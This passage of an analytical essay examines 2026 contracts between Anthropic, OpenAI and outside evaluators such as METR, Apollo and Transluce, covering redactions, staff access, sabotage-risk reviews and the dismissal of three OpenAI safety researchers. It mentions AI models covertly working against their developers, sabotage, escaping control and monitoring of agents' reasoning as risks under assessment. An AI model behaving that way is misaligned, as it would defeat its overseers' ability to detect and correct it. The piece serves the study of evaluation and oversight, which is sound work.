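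The contract also has to state whether the model stays in use during an appeal. The developer benefits from delay if it does, and an evaluator who wants a longer pause can get one by appealing if it has to be withdrawn. A two-week deadline limits how much either side can gain this way. The procedure also helps only if someone uses it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

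### What the 2026 agreements allow

The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI reached with embedded evaluators in autumn 2026 cover access and publication in much more detail than what the developer must do with a finding. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo published, and Transluce sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

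| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with set exceptions | Only with people OpenAI has approved | Only with people OpenAI has approved |
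| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Describing the limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Will list refused requests and say how they affected its conclusions |

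Apollo's six researchers will spend four months assessing four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property. Transluce has six weeks from early December and can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

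METR's main assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. The agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, was only preliminary.

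Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will analyse OpenAI's models during training and help to debug them. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check.

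**Staff access.** By default, Anthropic lets its employees talk to METR about anything except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. OpenAI uses a list of approved people. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule will probably deter employees from raising concerns privately with Apollo. OpenAI also approves Transluce's on-site staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

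**Attestation.** Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is defensible, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it lets OpenAI keep an accurate and damaging remark out of the report when no document confirms it.

Apollo's right to disclose a refusal limits the damage. Suppose OpenAI would refuse to attest to 60% of damaging statements and 20% of harmless ones. A refusal is then three times as likely for a damaging statement as for a harmless one, so a reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the statement was damaging should raise that to 43%. If OpenAI expects readers to reason like this, it has a motive to attest to harmless statements promptly.

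Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly contest a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the company is building three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The top tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

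Public criticism is METR's main recourse when it disagrees with a redaction. Transluce can formally take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report. Its members have some authority over the company, but they belong to the organisation under assessment. Neither contract provides for a neutral reader who could see a disputed passage and decide whether it falls within a category that may be redacted. Such a reader would need perhaps a week and a confidentiality agreement, and would protect both the company from false accusations and the evaluator from self-serving redactions.

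Transluce has editorial control of its report and will describe its conditions under the AEF-1 standard, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This may be the most serious restriction in any of the agreements, because developers often use their most capable models internally for months before release, and the public report will leave those models out. The clause applies whatever Transluce finds, so readers can't infer anything from the missing results.

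### METR's assessments of Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before gaining employee-like access, and these reviews show how the two sides handled disagreement under looser arrangements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare the full text with what the public would see. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

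Anthropic revised its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) therefore published reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

The two disagreed more sharply over the February 2026 report's claim that automated AI research posed very low risk. METR objected in particular to a survey of how staff used the models, because it considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

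Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any particular redactions in that report. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic summarised without publishing, including the survey and internal tests, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A developer can easily avoid a right to criticise redactions by never putting the evidence in the document, so the right should cover any evidence the developer relies on and withholds.

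The fullest test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR interviewed staff and spent 11 weeks with internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

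Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because its evidence included newer models that Anthropic had not released, though 1.7 is well within METR's interval. A ban on publishing results from internal models can hide such evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

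The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves. METR warned that its index might overstate the improvement, since it measures tasks that are easy to check.

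Anthropic disputed little of this. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The consequences of the findings were less settled. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who thought, after reading the report and Anthropic's safety policy, that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

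The main dispute was over what the public could see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, including, according to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could publish its conclusions and describe the redactions. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's unofficial German translation of the report, mentions a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

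In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and had made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, because explaining why research has sped up partly explains how to speed it up. But any developer could make the same argument about almost any evidence of this kind, and outsiders can't test it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

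The subject of an assessment seems to affect how much a developer redacts. In the Frontier Risk Report on four companies, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. Information about whether an agent could escape control is less useful to a competitor than information about how a company trains its models. McCandlish said that the acceleration study was separate from the embedded programme, whose redaction categories are supposed to be narrower. Those categories will make a difference only if they don't cover everything commercially sensitive about training.

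An evaluator that can't show its evidence can still publish its risk estimates from before and after seeing that evidence. If the evaluator in the worked example reports that secret evidence moved it from 20% to 56%, readers can work out that it gave the evidence a likelihood ratio of 5. A reader who started at 2% can then move to 9% instead of ignoring the report or adopting the evaluator's 56%. This lets readers who trust the evaluator's reading of the evidence use it without accepting the evaluator's prior.

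### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because staff can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

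Mother Jones argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators examine and gives each investigator different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on the lawsuit, and the published terms support most of it.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It notes that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the evaluators have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but not Altman's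 stronger promise. He still welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible evaluators.

A short pilot is a defensible way to begin, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. A contract could make the later stages less dependent on goodwill by stating now what access the evaluator will receive if the pilot passes a security review. A harsh first report then couldn't be the reason for a narrower second contract.

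### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said in its first statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*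 (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns at OpenAI.

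OpenAI answered on October 9 in a note, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It gave no specifics, saying employment matters are private.

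Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't fairly publish, and the researchers can't rebut an accusation they haven't seen. Korbak had feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR, though on narrower terms than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose an evaluator puts the risk of a serious flaw at 20%, and three employees would know about the flaw if it existed. If each would independently mention it in an interview half the time, silence from all three should lower the evaluator's estimate to 3%. If fear cuts that chance to one in ten, the same silence lowers the estimate only to 15%, which is still above the release limit. Fear among staff therefore hurts even a developer whose model is sound,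 because their silence becomes much weaker evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

A contract can reduce that fear by stating what employees may share with the evaluator and through which channel. It can also require the developer to give an outside reviewer written reasons before dismissing anyone who has dealt with the evaluator in the past year. The reviewer could examine the confidential evidence and tell the evaluator only whether it supports the dismissal. With such a review, OpenAI could have defended its decision without publishing private employment records, and the remaining staff would have known whether it was safe to keep talking to METR.
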